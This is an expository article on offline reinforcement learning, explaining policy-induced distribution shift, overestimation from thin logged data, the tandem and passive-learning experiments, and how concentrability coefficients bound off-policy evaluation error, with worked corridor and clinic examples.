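# Policy-induced distribution shift and concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

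## Which distribution shifts when a policy is learned from logged data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, observing the result and receiving a reward after each one. The goal is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most methods find this rule by trial and error, which works in a simulated game, but few hospitals would let a partly trained program experiment on patients. Offline reinforcement learning chooses a rule without new trials, using a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of patients' treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the actions. A log might also hold conversations between customers and human staff, or everything a robot did in earlier tasks.

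A learned policy can improve on the policy that produced the log only by acting differently. It may therefore reach states and take actions that the log hardly contains, where estimates that are accurate on average over the log can be wrong. Concentrability coefficients measure the mismatch between the distribution of states and actions under the learned policy and the distribution in the log.

### States, policies and values

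Suppose a clinic sees patients with high blood pressure once a month. A *state* describes the current situation, here the patient's blood pressure and general health. An *action* is one of the available choices, such as raising the dose of a drug. The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result, say 1 for a month without complications and 0 otherwise. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities and the rewards make up the environment.

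A *policy*, written π, assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. "Raise the dose whenever the upper reading exceeds 150" is a policy with no randomness. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a good month earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, that reward counts as 1 this month, 0.9 next month and 0.81 the month after. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, so three good months followed by only bad ones, which earn 0, give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The goal of offline learning is to find a policy π with a high expected return, J(π).

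The *Q-function* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. For the clinic, one of its values answers how well a patient would do if the doctor raised the dose today and kept to the 150 rule afterwards. The log does not list such values, because the physicians were not following that rule. Learners get at them through the *Bellman operator*, which takes any guess f at the Q-function and returns another:

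(T^π f)(s, a) = E[r + γ f(s′, π)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and f(s′, π) the average of f over the actions that π takes there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the operation as a one-step lookahead. It leaves only the true Q-function unchanged, so for any other guess f, the *Bellman error* f − T^π f is nonzero somewhere. Suppose a table of guesses values raising the dose at 5, and the month brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state that the table values at 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lookahead gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the Bellman error is 5 − 4.6 = 0.4.

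Whoever or whatever made the logged decisions followed the *behavior policy*; in the clinic, that is the physicians' prescribing habits. The *data distribution* d^D gives the frequency of each state-action pair in the log. If 3 in every 100 records show a reading above 150 and a raised dose, d^D is 0.03 for that pair. The *occupancy* d^π gives the frequency with which π visits each pair when it runs, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

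d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The 150 rule raises the dose at every reading above 150, so its occupancy at the same pair might be 0.20. *Policy-induced shift* is this difference between d^π and d^D when the policy changes but the environment stays the same.

The data distribution need not be the occupancy of any policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes between logs collected by running a behavior policy and data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which may include states that no policy would easily reach. For example, an engineer can place a robot in any position. Much of the theory assumes independent draws even for ordinary logs, because successive records from the same source, such as one patient, depend on each other and complicate the statistics.

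### Why supervised learning escapes the problem

Supervised learning, which trains a program to predict labels from examples, also uses a fixed dataset. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, attribute its success to how easily the error rate of any given predictor can be estimated, a fact they think gets too little credit. For example, a program that recognizes cats can be tested on n labeled images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction it gets wrong is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate. This margin is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence. The same images can be used to test another program, because neither program affects which images are collected.

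A policy influences which states it encounters later. For example, a doctor who raises a patient's dose in March affects the patient's condition in April. Judging a new policy from the log therefore means asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual queries, and point out that standard machine learning tools assume test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

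A result that Levine and colleagues take from earlier work by Ross and others shows that a change in the visited states can cause mistakes even when learning doesn't involve estimating or maximizing rewards. Suppose every logged state is labeled with the best action, and a policy learns to copy the labels with an error probability of ε on states like those in the log. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the training states come from the learned policy's own runs, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can lead the policy to states unlike those in the log, where the 1 percent error rate no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

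### A corridor

The two distributions are easy to compute in an invented example, a corridor of three successive states. In each state, the behavior policy goes forward with probability 0.1, and any other action ends the episode. The candidate policy always goes forward.

| Forward action taken in | Probability in a logged episode | Probability under always-forward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
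| Second state | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Third state | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

Multiplying both probabilities in a row by the same discount weight, (1 − γ)γ^t, turns them into occupancies and leaves their ratio unchanged. The last ratio is the product of three action ratios, 10 × 10 × 10. Jiang and Xie give the general rule that the probability of a sequence of states and actions under π, divided by its probability under the behavior policy, is the product of the action ratios along the sequence. The transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. In the corridor, only one path leads to each state, so the ratio for the path is also the ratio for the state-action pair. Where many paths lead to the same state, the ratio of occupancies can be far smaller than the ratio for a single path.

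Now suppose a model fitted to the log predicts a reward of 1 for the third forward step, where the true reward is 0, and is exact everywhere else. Its error averages 0.001 per logged episode, but is 1 in every episode under the always-forward policy. Testing the model on held-out logged episodes would not expose this error, because they contain that step just as rarely.

An agent that could keep interacting with the environment would reach the end of the corridor, find no reward and correct its estimate. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the classical offline setting does not allow this, because it treats the learned policy as the final product and does not include further interaction in the learning objective.

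### Noise, shift and a changed environment

Policy-induced shift is distinct from sampling noise, the error that comes from having finitely many records. Collecting more episodes with the same policy reduces the noise but leaves the shift unchanged. A log of 10,000 corridor episodes contains about ten third forward steps. If the reward there were a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, the average over ten records would have a standard error of about 0.16. A million episodes would supply about 1,000 such records and reduce the standard error to about 0.016, but the density ratio is 1,000 for both logs. This ratio determines how slowly the noise falls at the steps the new policy takes. Estimating the reward at the third step as precisely as at the first takes a hundred times as many episodes. A log of only 1,000 episodes has a probability of about 0.37 of not containing the third step at all.

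If a learner keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair, unlimited data eventually make the relevant estimates accurate, provided the behavior policy tries each relevant action at least occasionally. But more data do not remove the error when one simple function has to fit all the pairs. Suppose the true reward for going forward is 1 in the first two states and 0 in the third, and the learner fits a single constant to all forward steps. As the log grows, the constant that minimizes squared error over it approaches 0.11/0.111, or about 0.99. For the always-forward policy, which takes each of the three steps equally often, the best constant (ignoring discounting) is 2/3. The two constants differ because no single constant matches the true reward in all three states, a condition statisticians call misspecification, in which the true function lies outside the class of functions being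 fitted.

Papers often also use "distribution shift" for a change in the environment, which is a separate problem. For example, the clinic's supplier might alter the drug so that the same dose has a different effect on the same patient. Concentrability does not describe this change, because it compares how often state-action pairs occur under the assumption that each pair still leads to the same rewards and next states. Even if a policy is identical to the behavior policy, and so has a density ratio of 1 everywhere, its predicted return can be wrong after such a change.

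*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) bounds the effect of a change in transition probabilities while the policy stays fixed. Suppose no event's probability under the transitions differs by more than ε_P between training and use. Then the absolute changes in state frequencies sum to at most 2γε_P/(1 − γ), and the return changes by at most 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.9, if the transitions change by one percentage point, these bounds are 0.18 for the frequencies and 1.8 R_max for the return, which cannot exceed 10 R_max under any policy.

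Logged data cannot show how much the environment has changed since the data was collected, no matter how much of it there is. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies one-step decisions in which an option's average reward may differ between the log and live use. Its method requires a known upper limit on this difference for each option, which the paper describes as information-theoretically necessary. For sequential problems, Chen and colleagues cover distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which specifies a set of possible transition probabilities around those that generated the data and optimizes the policy for the worst of them.

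### The one-step case: language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers start with a model that can already respond to a user's questions. They collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores any response to any prompt. A reinforcement learning method then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes methods that reward answers a computer can check.

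The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on score differences.

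In the terms used above, the language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a complete response is the action. The episode ends after one response, so there is no next state. The behavior policy is the reference policy, the model that wrote the responses people compared. If the prompts keep coming from the same source, training cannot change how often each one appears, so only the distribution of responses to each prompt shifts. The density ratio for a prompt x and response y is then π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

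Although this is treated as a single step, a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. If training raises each token's probability by a factor of 1.05, a 200-token response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Standard language models give every possible response some positive probability, so the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is always finite, but it can be so large that no realistic set of comparisons would contain the response.

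Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze how this affects the reward model. Its parameters are the best fit to comparisons of the original model's responses. After its first update, the policy produces different responses, and other parameters would generally fit comparisons of those better. The best parameters change because the reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, as with the constant fitted to the corridor. Ackermann and colleagues show that, as a result, even unlimited comparisons from the original model may not lead to the best policy. They offer this as an explanation of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while response quality stalls or falls.

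To limit the movement, RLHF commonly subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the old one rarely produced. The same formula applies to whole episodes. In the corridor, the always-forward policy produces only one sequence, which is 1,000 times as likely under that policy as under the behavior policy, so the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

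## Why does optimization move a policy away from its data?

Suppose a greedy learner makes a single decision among 101 actions by choosing the one with the highest estimated reward. One action has a true average reward of 0.3, and the log contains enough records of it to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.02. The other hundred have a true average of 0, and the log contains so few records of each that their estimates have a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of these hundred estimates is on average about 0.5, or 2.5 standard errors above zero. The learner therefore picks one of the hundred in more than 99 percent of such logs, with a predicted reward of about 0.5 and a true average of 0.

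### The best of many noisy estimates

Each of the hundred estimates is correct on average, but selecting the highest one introduces bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how AI models are ranked, includes a short proof of this for independent estimates with the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one estimate is at most x. The probability that all N estimates are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. So if there is any noise, the highest estimate has a larger expected value than any single estimate.

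This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The highest estimate among ten worthless actions would average 0.31, and among a thousand it would average 0.65. The bias is also proportional to the standard error. If the log contained as many records of each worthless action as of the good one, the highest estimate among the hundred worthless actions would average 0.05, and the learner would almost always choose the good action.

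Large errors occur mostly for actions with few records. A large negative error makes the learner avoid an action, which does no harm if the action is worthless, while a large positive error makes the learner choose it. Suppose a single reward has a standard deviation of 1. The standard errors above then correspond to 2,500 records of the good action and 25 of each worthless one, or 5,000 in total. Always taking the good action gives a density ratio of 2, because the behavior policy took it half the time, while always taking one particular worthless action gives a ratio of 200. The greedy learner ends up choosing a worthless action, although its objective doesn't favor rare actions.

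A larger log does not help if the extra records are all of the action it already covers well. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The log contains N − 1 records of the better action and one of the worse. They prove that the greedy learner loses at least 0.075 on average, however large N is. As N grows, the exact average loss approaches 0.16, the probability that the single reward recorded for the worse action exceeds 1.

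*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a stronger result for rewards between 0 and 1. For any log size of at least 500, there is a problem in which the behavior policy takes the best action more than 90 percent of the time, but the greedy choice loses nearly 0.3 on average. In such a problem, choosing the most frequent action in the log would do far better, with an expected loss that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. The greedy rule fails because it ignores how many records each estimate is based on. Lower confidence bounds account for this by subtracting more from estimates with fewer records.

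### Values that no record corrects

In a problem with several steps, the learner needs estimates of the Q-function, and thin data can distort these even at state-action pairs that the log covers well. Jiang and Xie describe a basic method called fitted-Q evaluation. It starts from an arbitrary guess f₀ and repeatedly fits a new function to the log. In round k, the new function f_k should come as close as possible to the following target for each logged record (s, a, r, s′):

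r + γ f_{k−1}(s′, π)

Using earlier estimates as targets in this way is called bootstrapping. The record contains the state, action, reward and next state, but the policy π chooses the action at the next state. Suppose a patient's reading is 145 one month and 155 the next. If π raises the dose whenever the reading is above 150, the target for the first month uses the estimated value of raising the dose at 155. If no physician in the log did so at that reading, this estimate is a guess. The method minimizes the average squared error over logged state-action pairs, so no term in that average compares the guess with an observed outcome.

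Q-learning, which looks for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, uses the highest estimate at the next state:

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is dangerous offline because the maximum selects the largest overestimate, possibly for an action that never occurs in the log, and bootstrapping then passes that error back to earlier steps. Suppose a step with no immediate reward leads to the state with 101 actions described above. At γ = 0.9, the target for that step averages about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whereas the correct value is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Thousands of records of the earlier step would not correct this, because each would have the same inflated target.

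These errors can accumulate over many steps. Suppose that all rewards are 0, that each state offers a hundred actions leading to the same next state, and that each fitted value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest value in a state is on average 0.5 plus 0.9 times the highest value in the next state. Over a long sequence of states, this average approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, although every true value is 0.

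*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for errors that arise when the policy's state-action pairs differ from those in the log. It lists three sources. The log may contain no records near a pair that the policy needs, or too few to estimate how often each next state follows. Even with enough records, the fitting procedure weights each pair in proportion to its frequency in the log, as with the constant fitted to the corridor. Reweighting the records to match the new policy can help with this third source, but only for pairs that the log contains. Fujimoto et al. point out that extrapolation errors need not be positive on average, but the maximization turns them into persistent overestimation.

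A neural network assigns a value to every action, including those it was never trained on. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports severe overestimation when a network fitted to points from a small region extends their trend in a straight line beyond it. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced the problem but did not remove it. *SMAC* (2026) describes how the policy can worsen overestimation during training through a loop in which overestimated actions raise the targets, and the raised values make the policy more likely to choose those actions.

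An online learner can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline learner can't collect the new records this requires. In the example with 101 actions, an estimate of 0.5 based on 25 records falls below 0.3 after 17 more tries with an average reward of 0. On average, only about seven of the worthless actions have estimates above 0.3, so an online learner can rule them out fairly quickly. Fujimoto and his coauthors note that overestimation can be useful online, because it leads the agent to collect data where its estimates are uncertain.

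### Learning from another agent's log

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, in the paper that introduced BCQ, a method that keeps the learned policy close to the logged actions. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimated values. In each of three settings, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and produced a log, and a second DDPG agent learned from that log without acting during training.

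| Setting | Log | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All the first agent's experience from 1 million training steps, with strong random noise added to its actions | Highly unstable value estimates and worse performance than the first agent |
| Concurrent | The first agent's growing log, with weaker noise; both agents learn from it as it grows | A large performance gap in every trial and diverging value estimates |
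| Imitation | 1 million steps by an already trained agent | Rapidly diverging value estimates and failure to learn |

In the imitation setting, the second agent failed even though the log contained the best decisions. An expert's log has few records of bad actions, so it does little to correct a network that overestimates them, and the agent soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken. In the concurrent setting, the data were clearly sufficient for the first agent to learn from, and Fujimoto and his coauthors conclude that differences between the two agents' initial policies were enough to cause the gap. The first agent tended to try the actions it overestimated and record the results, but the second agent's overestimates added no such records.

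A follow-up by Fujimoto and others, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found similar failures on Atari games. Trained on data from a single behavior policy, the existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an agent trained online. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

### The tandem experiments

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studies the concurrent setting on a larger scale. Its setup is based on a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein, in which two kittens received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement that produced it. Only that kitten developed adequate vision. In the paper's version, an active agent plays a game while a passive agent learns from the same batches of records in the same order. The two networks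 have the same design but different random starting weights.

Both agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which one network chooses the next action and an older copy of it estimates that action's value, which is meant to reduce the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. The active agent played each of 57 Atari games for up to 200 million steps, and both agents learned from batches drawn from its most recent million steps. The passive agent generally performed much worse. The two agents' value estimates tended to be similar for actions that the active agent preferred, but less so for other actions. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 percent of logged states, averaged over the games.

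In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. Poor performance was much more widespread, so overestimation could not fully explain it. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore examined three possible causes separately: bootstrapping, the data distribution, and function approximation, which here means using a network that generalizes from some state-action pairs to others.

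One experiment tested bootstrapping by giving the passive agent targets computed from the active agent's networks. Both agents then received the same sequence of targets, which was good enough for the active agent to learn to play well. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the performance gap shrank only a little, and the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Shared targets exist only for logged actions, so errors in the values of other actions can remain, and a small overestimate of one of those actions is enough to change the passive agent's choice.

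A second version of the experiment, the forked tandem, removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent normally for part of the run, copied it, and froze the original's policy. The copy then kept learning from new data that the frozen policy produced. Although the copy started with a near-optimal policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the researchers froze the log instead of the policy, so that the copy learned from a fixed set of a million records produced by the agent's many successive policies. This suggests that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount, since the frozen policy could supply unlimited new records.

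They then removed bootstrapping and the maximum from the copy's training. Its network learned to predict the returns that the frozen policy had obtained, which is ordinary supervised learning. The prediction error on those data fell, yet performance collapsed when the copy chose actions according to its predictions. The data matched the policy being evaluated, so the mismatch arose only when the agent switched to the actions with the highest predicted returns, some of which were rare in the data and overestimated.

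### Data, function approximation and bootstrapping

Together, these tests show that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but isn't necessary for it, since the passive agent failed even without it. There is good evidence that the data distribution contributed. The active agent took a random action with a small probability at each step, and raising that probability improved the passive agent's performance relative to the active one. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous action, had no substantial effect. Unlike that kind of randomness in the game, random choices by the agent add data on actions it otherwise rarely takes.

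The passive agent did worse when it made additional updates on the same data, and a larger store of past records mostly delayed its decline. The most effective remedy was data from its own play. Replacing 10 to 20 percent of the records in its training batches with this data substantially reduced the gap, and an even mixture eliminated it.

The case against function approximation is less direct. When the passive network copied the active network's values for all actions, not only the logged ones, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. The network could therefore represent much better values than it learned from the log. In another test, the passive agent reused the active agent's first four layers, trained only the last one, and performed about as well as the active agent. Ostrovski and his coauthors take this as an indirect sign that errors in generalization cause the gap, because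 the passive network had less freedom to generalize differently. But the shared layers also gave it the benefit of the active agent's training, so the test does not fully isolate the cause.

They also varied network size on smaller control tasks, but they reported the results inconsistently. The main text associates wider networks with a smaller gap and deeper networks with a larger one, while the appendix reports the opposite. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether larger networks would help.

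Data distribution and function approximation are best understood as a joint cause. A network can have persistent errors at rare state-action pairs because it fits the frequent ones better, unlike a table with a separate entry for each pair. Optimization then selects the actions whose values these errors inflate. Even small differences in behavior can lead to unfamiliar states, as with the policy that copied labeled actions, and the network's errors may be even larger in those states.

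Ostrovski and his coauthors go further and conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularization or other built-in constraints prevent it. Their experiments support this for an unmodified value-learning algorithm with a limited store of records. Agarwal and others had earlier obtained strong offline results on Atari, which Ostrovski's group attributes to a much larger log of 200 million records. The instability may be far less damaging with that much varied data.

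### A replication with learned simulators

The experiments from 2018 and 2021 used agents that learn values directly from the log. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem comparison with DreamerV3. This agent first learns a world model, a network that simulates the environment, and then trains its policy inside that simulation. The 31 tasks included robot locomotion, object manipulation and simplified Atari games. Besides an active and a tandem agent, the researchers trained a passive agent that had access to the active agent's complete log from the start.

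Both offline agents often did worse than the active one, especially the tandem agent. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The researchers also counted how many times each place on the trained agents' paths appeared in the log. The median was 650 visits for the active agent's path, 54.5 for the passive agent's and 37 for the tandem agent's. All three had trained on data from the same source, but the offline agents' policies led them to parts of the maze that were much rarer in that data.

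Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute this to training, which moves the policy toward places where the world model wrongly predicts a reward. The active agent then goes there and collects data that correct the model, but the offline agents do not. An inaccurate world model was not the only cause, because an offline agent given the active agent's world model still performed worse, slightly in some tasks and substantially in others.

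The passive agent did solve the simplified version of Space Invaders, and it learned faster than the active agent, presumably because it had successful episodes to learn from at the start. However, training only on the later half of the active agent's log, which contained its most skilled play, made performance worse, much as in Fujimoto's imitation setting. Logs from an agent that deliberately explored generally helped the offline agents. In two difficult robot tasks, though, purely exploratory data gave much worse results than data from an agent pursuing the task. Data collected with a mixture of the two aims worked better in the one task where the researchers examined it closely.

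Adding data from the passive agent's own behavior, equal to about 10 percent of the log, generally restored its performance to the active agent's level. When the researchers collected such data only after the world model's errors became unusually large on the agent's own episodes, an average of 5.67 percent was enough for similar results. The replication extends the earlier findings to a different kind of learner but not to larger datasets, since each task had a budget of 1 million environment steps, compared with 200 million for each Atari game in the tandem study.

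## What does a concentrability coefficient measure?

A concentrability coefficient limits how much larger an average squared error can be when a particular policy π runs than it is over the log. By default it is the largest density ratio of π:

C_π = max_{s,a} d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a)

Both distributions sum to 1, so C_π is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two are identical. It is infinite if π visits a pair that has probability zero under the data distribution. When π is an optimal policy, Chen and colleagues read a value near 1 as a sign that the log resembles expert behavior, in which case imitating it may be enough.

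The coefficient matters even when no policy is being optimized. In the following derivation from Jiang and Xie, an analyst chooses π in advance and only wants to estimate its expected return J(π) from the log.

### From Bellman errors to the return

Suppose the analyst has fitted a function f as an estimate of Q^π. The average of f(s, π) over starting states, written J_f(π), is then the estimate of the return. Its error is exactly

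J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]

where E_{d^π} is the average over pairs drawn from the occupancy of π. To see why, follow one episode under π. On average, the Bellman error at step t is f(s_t, a_t) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}). Multiply it by γ^t and add up the steps. The last term at each step cancels the first term at the next one, which leaves the value of f at the start minus the discounted rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ) undoes the scaling that makes the occupancies add up to 1.

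In the corridor, suppose going forward earns rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. The always-forward policy then has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A model with the last reward wrongly set to 1 gives the forward actions values of 2.71, 1.9 and 1, so it predicts a return of 2.71. Its Bellman error is 1 at the third step and 0 at the first two, where each value equals the reward plus 0.9 times the next value. The third step has an occupancy of 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the average Bellman error is 0.081. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.81, the difference between 2.71 and 1.9.

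### What training controls

The log contains no samples from d^π, so the analyst cannot directly minimize the average in this identity. Training can only reduce the mean squared Bellman error over the data distribution, E_{d^D}[(f − T^π f)²]. This error is only 0.000081 for the mistaken corridor model, because the third forward step is a thousand times rarer in the log than under π.

Even this quantity is hard to estimate, because T^π f averages over possible next states and each record contains only one of them. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to states valued at 0 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the action's correct value is 1.8, so a function that assigns it 1.8 has no Bellman error there. But each record's target is either 0 or 3.6, so the squared difference is 3.24 in every record. Minimizing these differences would favor functions that give the two next states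 similar values, even when their true values differ.

Jiang and Xie describe a remedy from earlier work by Antos and others. For each candidate f, the analyst fits a second function g to the same targets. The squared error that remains after fitting g estimates the noise, and subtracting it from the squared error of f leaves an estimate of f's squared Bellman error. The method, Bellman residual minimization, picks the f with the smallest estimate.

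The guarantee for this method needs two assumptions about the class F from which f and g come:

- *Realizability* means that F contains the true function Q^π. This function has no Bellman error, so the best candidate in F must also have an estimated error close to zero.
- *Bellman completeness* means that F contains T^π f for every f in F. The best possible g is T^π f. If F lacks it, the remaining error of g is more than noise, and the subtraction makes f look better than it is.

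Under these assumptions, with n independent records and a finite class of |F| functions, the selected function f̂ satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_{d^D}[(f̂ − T^π f̂)²] ≲ V_max² log(|F|/δ)/n

The sign ≲ omits a constant factor, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is an upper limit on the return when rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The logarithm accounts for the extra error that can arise from choosing among many functions with the same data. Similar results hold for many infinite function classes, with another measure of size in place of |F|.

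### Why completeness is the harder condition

A finite class that is Bellman complete is also realizable, because repeatedly applying T^π to any function produces a sequence that converges to Q^π. A realizable class need not be complete. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness.

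In the corridor, for example, a class that contains only the true values of the forward actions, (1.9, 1, 0), is complete because T^π leaves them unchanged. Adding the mistaken function (2.71, 1.9, 1) breaks completeness, because the operator maps it to (2.71, 1.9, 0), which is not in the class. If we add that function, we must also add (2.71, 1, 0), which the operator maps to the true values, so the class is complete again with four functions. Jiang and Xie describe a general version of this repair for an analyst who knows a set of candidate environments that includes the true one. It enlarges the class only moderately, but few analysts have such a set.

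Using a richer function class can make completeness harder to satisfy, even though it can't worsen the best available fit in ordinary regression. The richer class must also contain the Bellman images of the functions added to it.

Chen and Jiang also consider an analyst who groups states and gives every state in a group the same value for each action. For the version of the operator that takes the best next action, they show that the resulting class is complete exactly when, for each action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. At the clinic, grouping patients by blood pressure alone would fail this test if older and younger patients with the same reading responded differently to a higher dose. Completeness also holds in a *linear MDP*, an environment whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state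 and action. The class of functions linear in those features is complete there because T^π turns every function into a member of that class.

### From the log to the policy

The identity for the return involves an average under d^π, while training controls a squared average under d^D. Three inequalities connect them. Writing b for the Bellman error f̂ − T^π f̂:

|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) E_{d^π}[|b|]

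≤ (1/(1 − γ)) √(E_{d^π}[b²])

≤ (1/(1 − γ)) √(C_π E_{d^D}[b²])

The first line gives up any cancellation between positive and negative errors. The second uses the fact that an average is never larger than the root of the mean square. The third changes the distribution. Each pair contributes d^π b² to the average under π, and since d^π is at most C_π d^D, this is at most C_π times its contribution under the log. Inserting the training guarantee gives the basic bound:

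|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C_π log(|F|/δ)/n)

For the mistaken corridor model, the last inequality holds with equality. The mean squared error is 0.000081 over the log and 1,000 times that, 0.081, under the always-forward policy. The second inequality is loose because it replaces the average error of 0.081 with √0.081, or about 0.285. The resulting bound on the return error is 2.85, while the actual error is 0.81.

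The number of records the bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to C_π. As an example, assume rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, a class of 1,000 functions and 95 percent confidence. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, with about 99,000 records if C_π = 1 and 99 million if C_π = 1,000. These numbers are sufficient, but an estimate may well be this accurate with fewer records.

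Outside one-step problems, the analyst usually cannot compute C_π because it depends on d^π, and therefore on transition probabilities at state-action pairs where the log may have few records. The bound still shows which logs would suffice for which policies.

### Covering states instead of trajectories

*Importance sampling* estimates J(π) without a value function. It multiplies the return of each logged episode by the product of that episode's action ratios, then averages the results. The estimate is correct on average if the behavior policy sometimes takes every action that π takes. It doesn't require realizability or completeness, and it still works when the recorded state omits information that affects what happens next.

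Its weakness is the size of the weights. If no single action ratio exceeds C_A and episodes last H steps, the weight can reach C_A^H, and Jiang and Xie give this bound for n logged episodes:

error ≲ V_max √(C_A^H log(1/δ)/n)

With a ratio of 2 and 100 steps, C_A^H is about 10³⁰. If π stays close enough to the behavior policy that no ratio exceeds 1.01, C_A^H is at most about 2.7. The method therefore suits small policy changes and one-step problems, such as choosing which article to show a visitor, where companies already use it.

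Jiang and Xie illustrate the alternative with an environment that has only one state. In a similar example that uses the corridor's probabilities, every action leads back to the same state, episodes last three steps, and the behavior policy takes a certain action with probability 0.1. The candidate policy always takes that action.

| Step | Density ratio in the corridor | Density ratio with one repeated state | Importance weight so far, in both |
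|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Third | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The coefficient C_π is 1,000 in the corridor but 10 in the one-state environment, although the weight of the whole episode is 1,000 in both. A log of 1,000 episodes from the one-state environment has about 300 records of the candidate's action. If the action's reward has a standard deviation of 1, averaging these records estimates its mean reward with a standard error of about 0.06. Importance sampling can use only episodes in which the action occurs three times in a row, and the log has one such episode on average.

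This reduction depends on the state containing everything that affects later rewards and transitions. If the third reward in this example depended on the first two actions, the state would have to include them. With a separate state for each history, the ratios would again be 10, 100 and 1,000, as in the corridor.

### Variants of the coefficient

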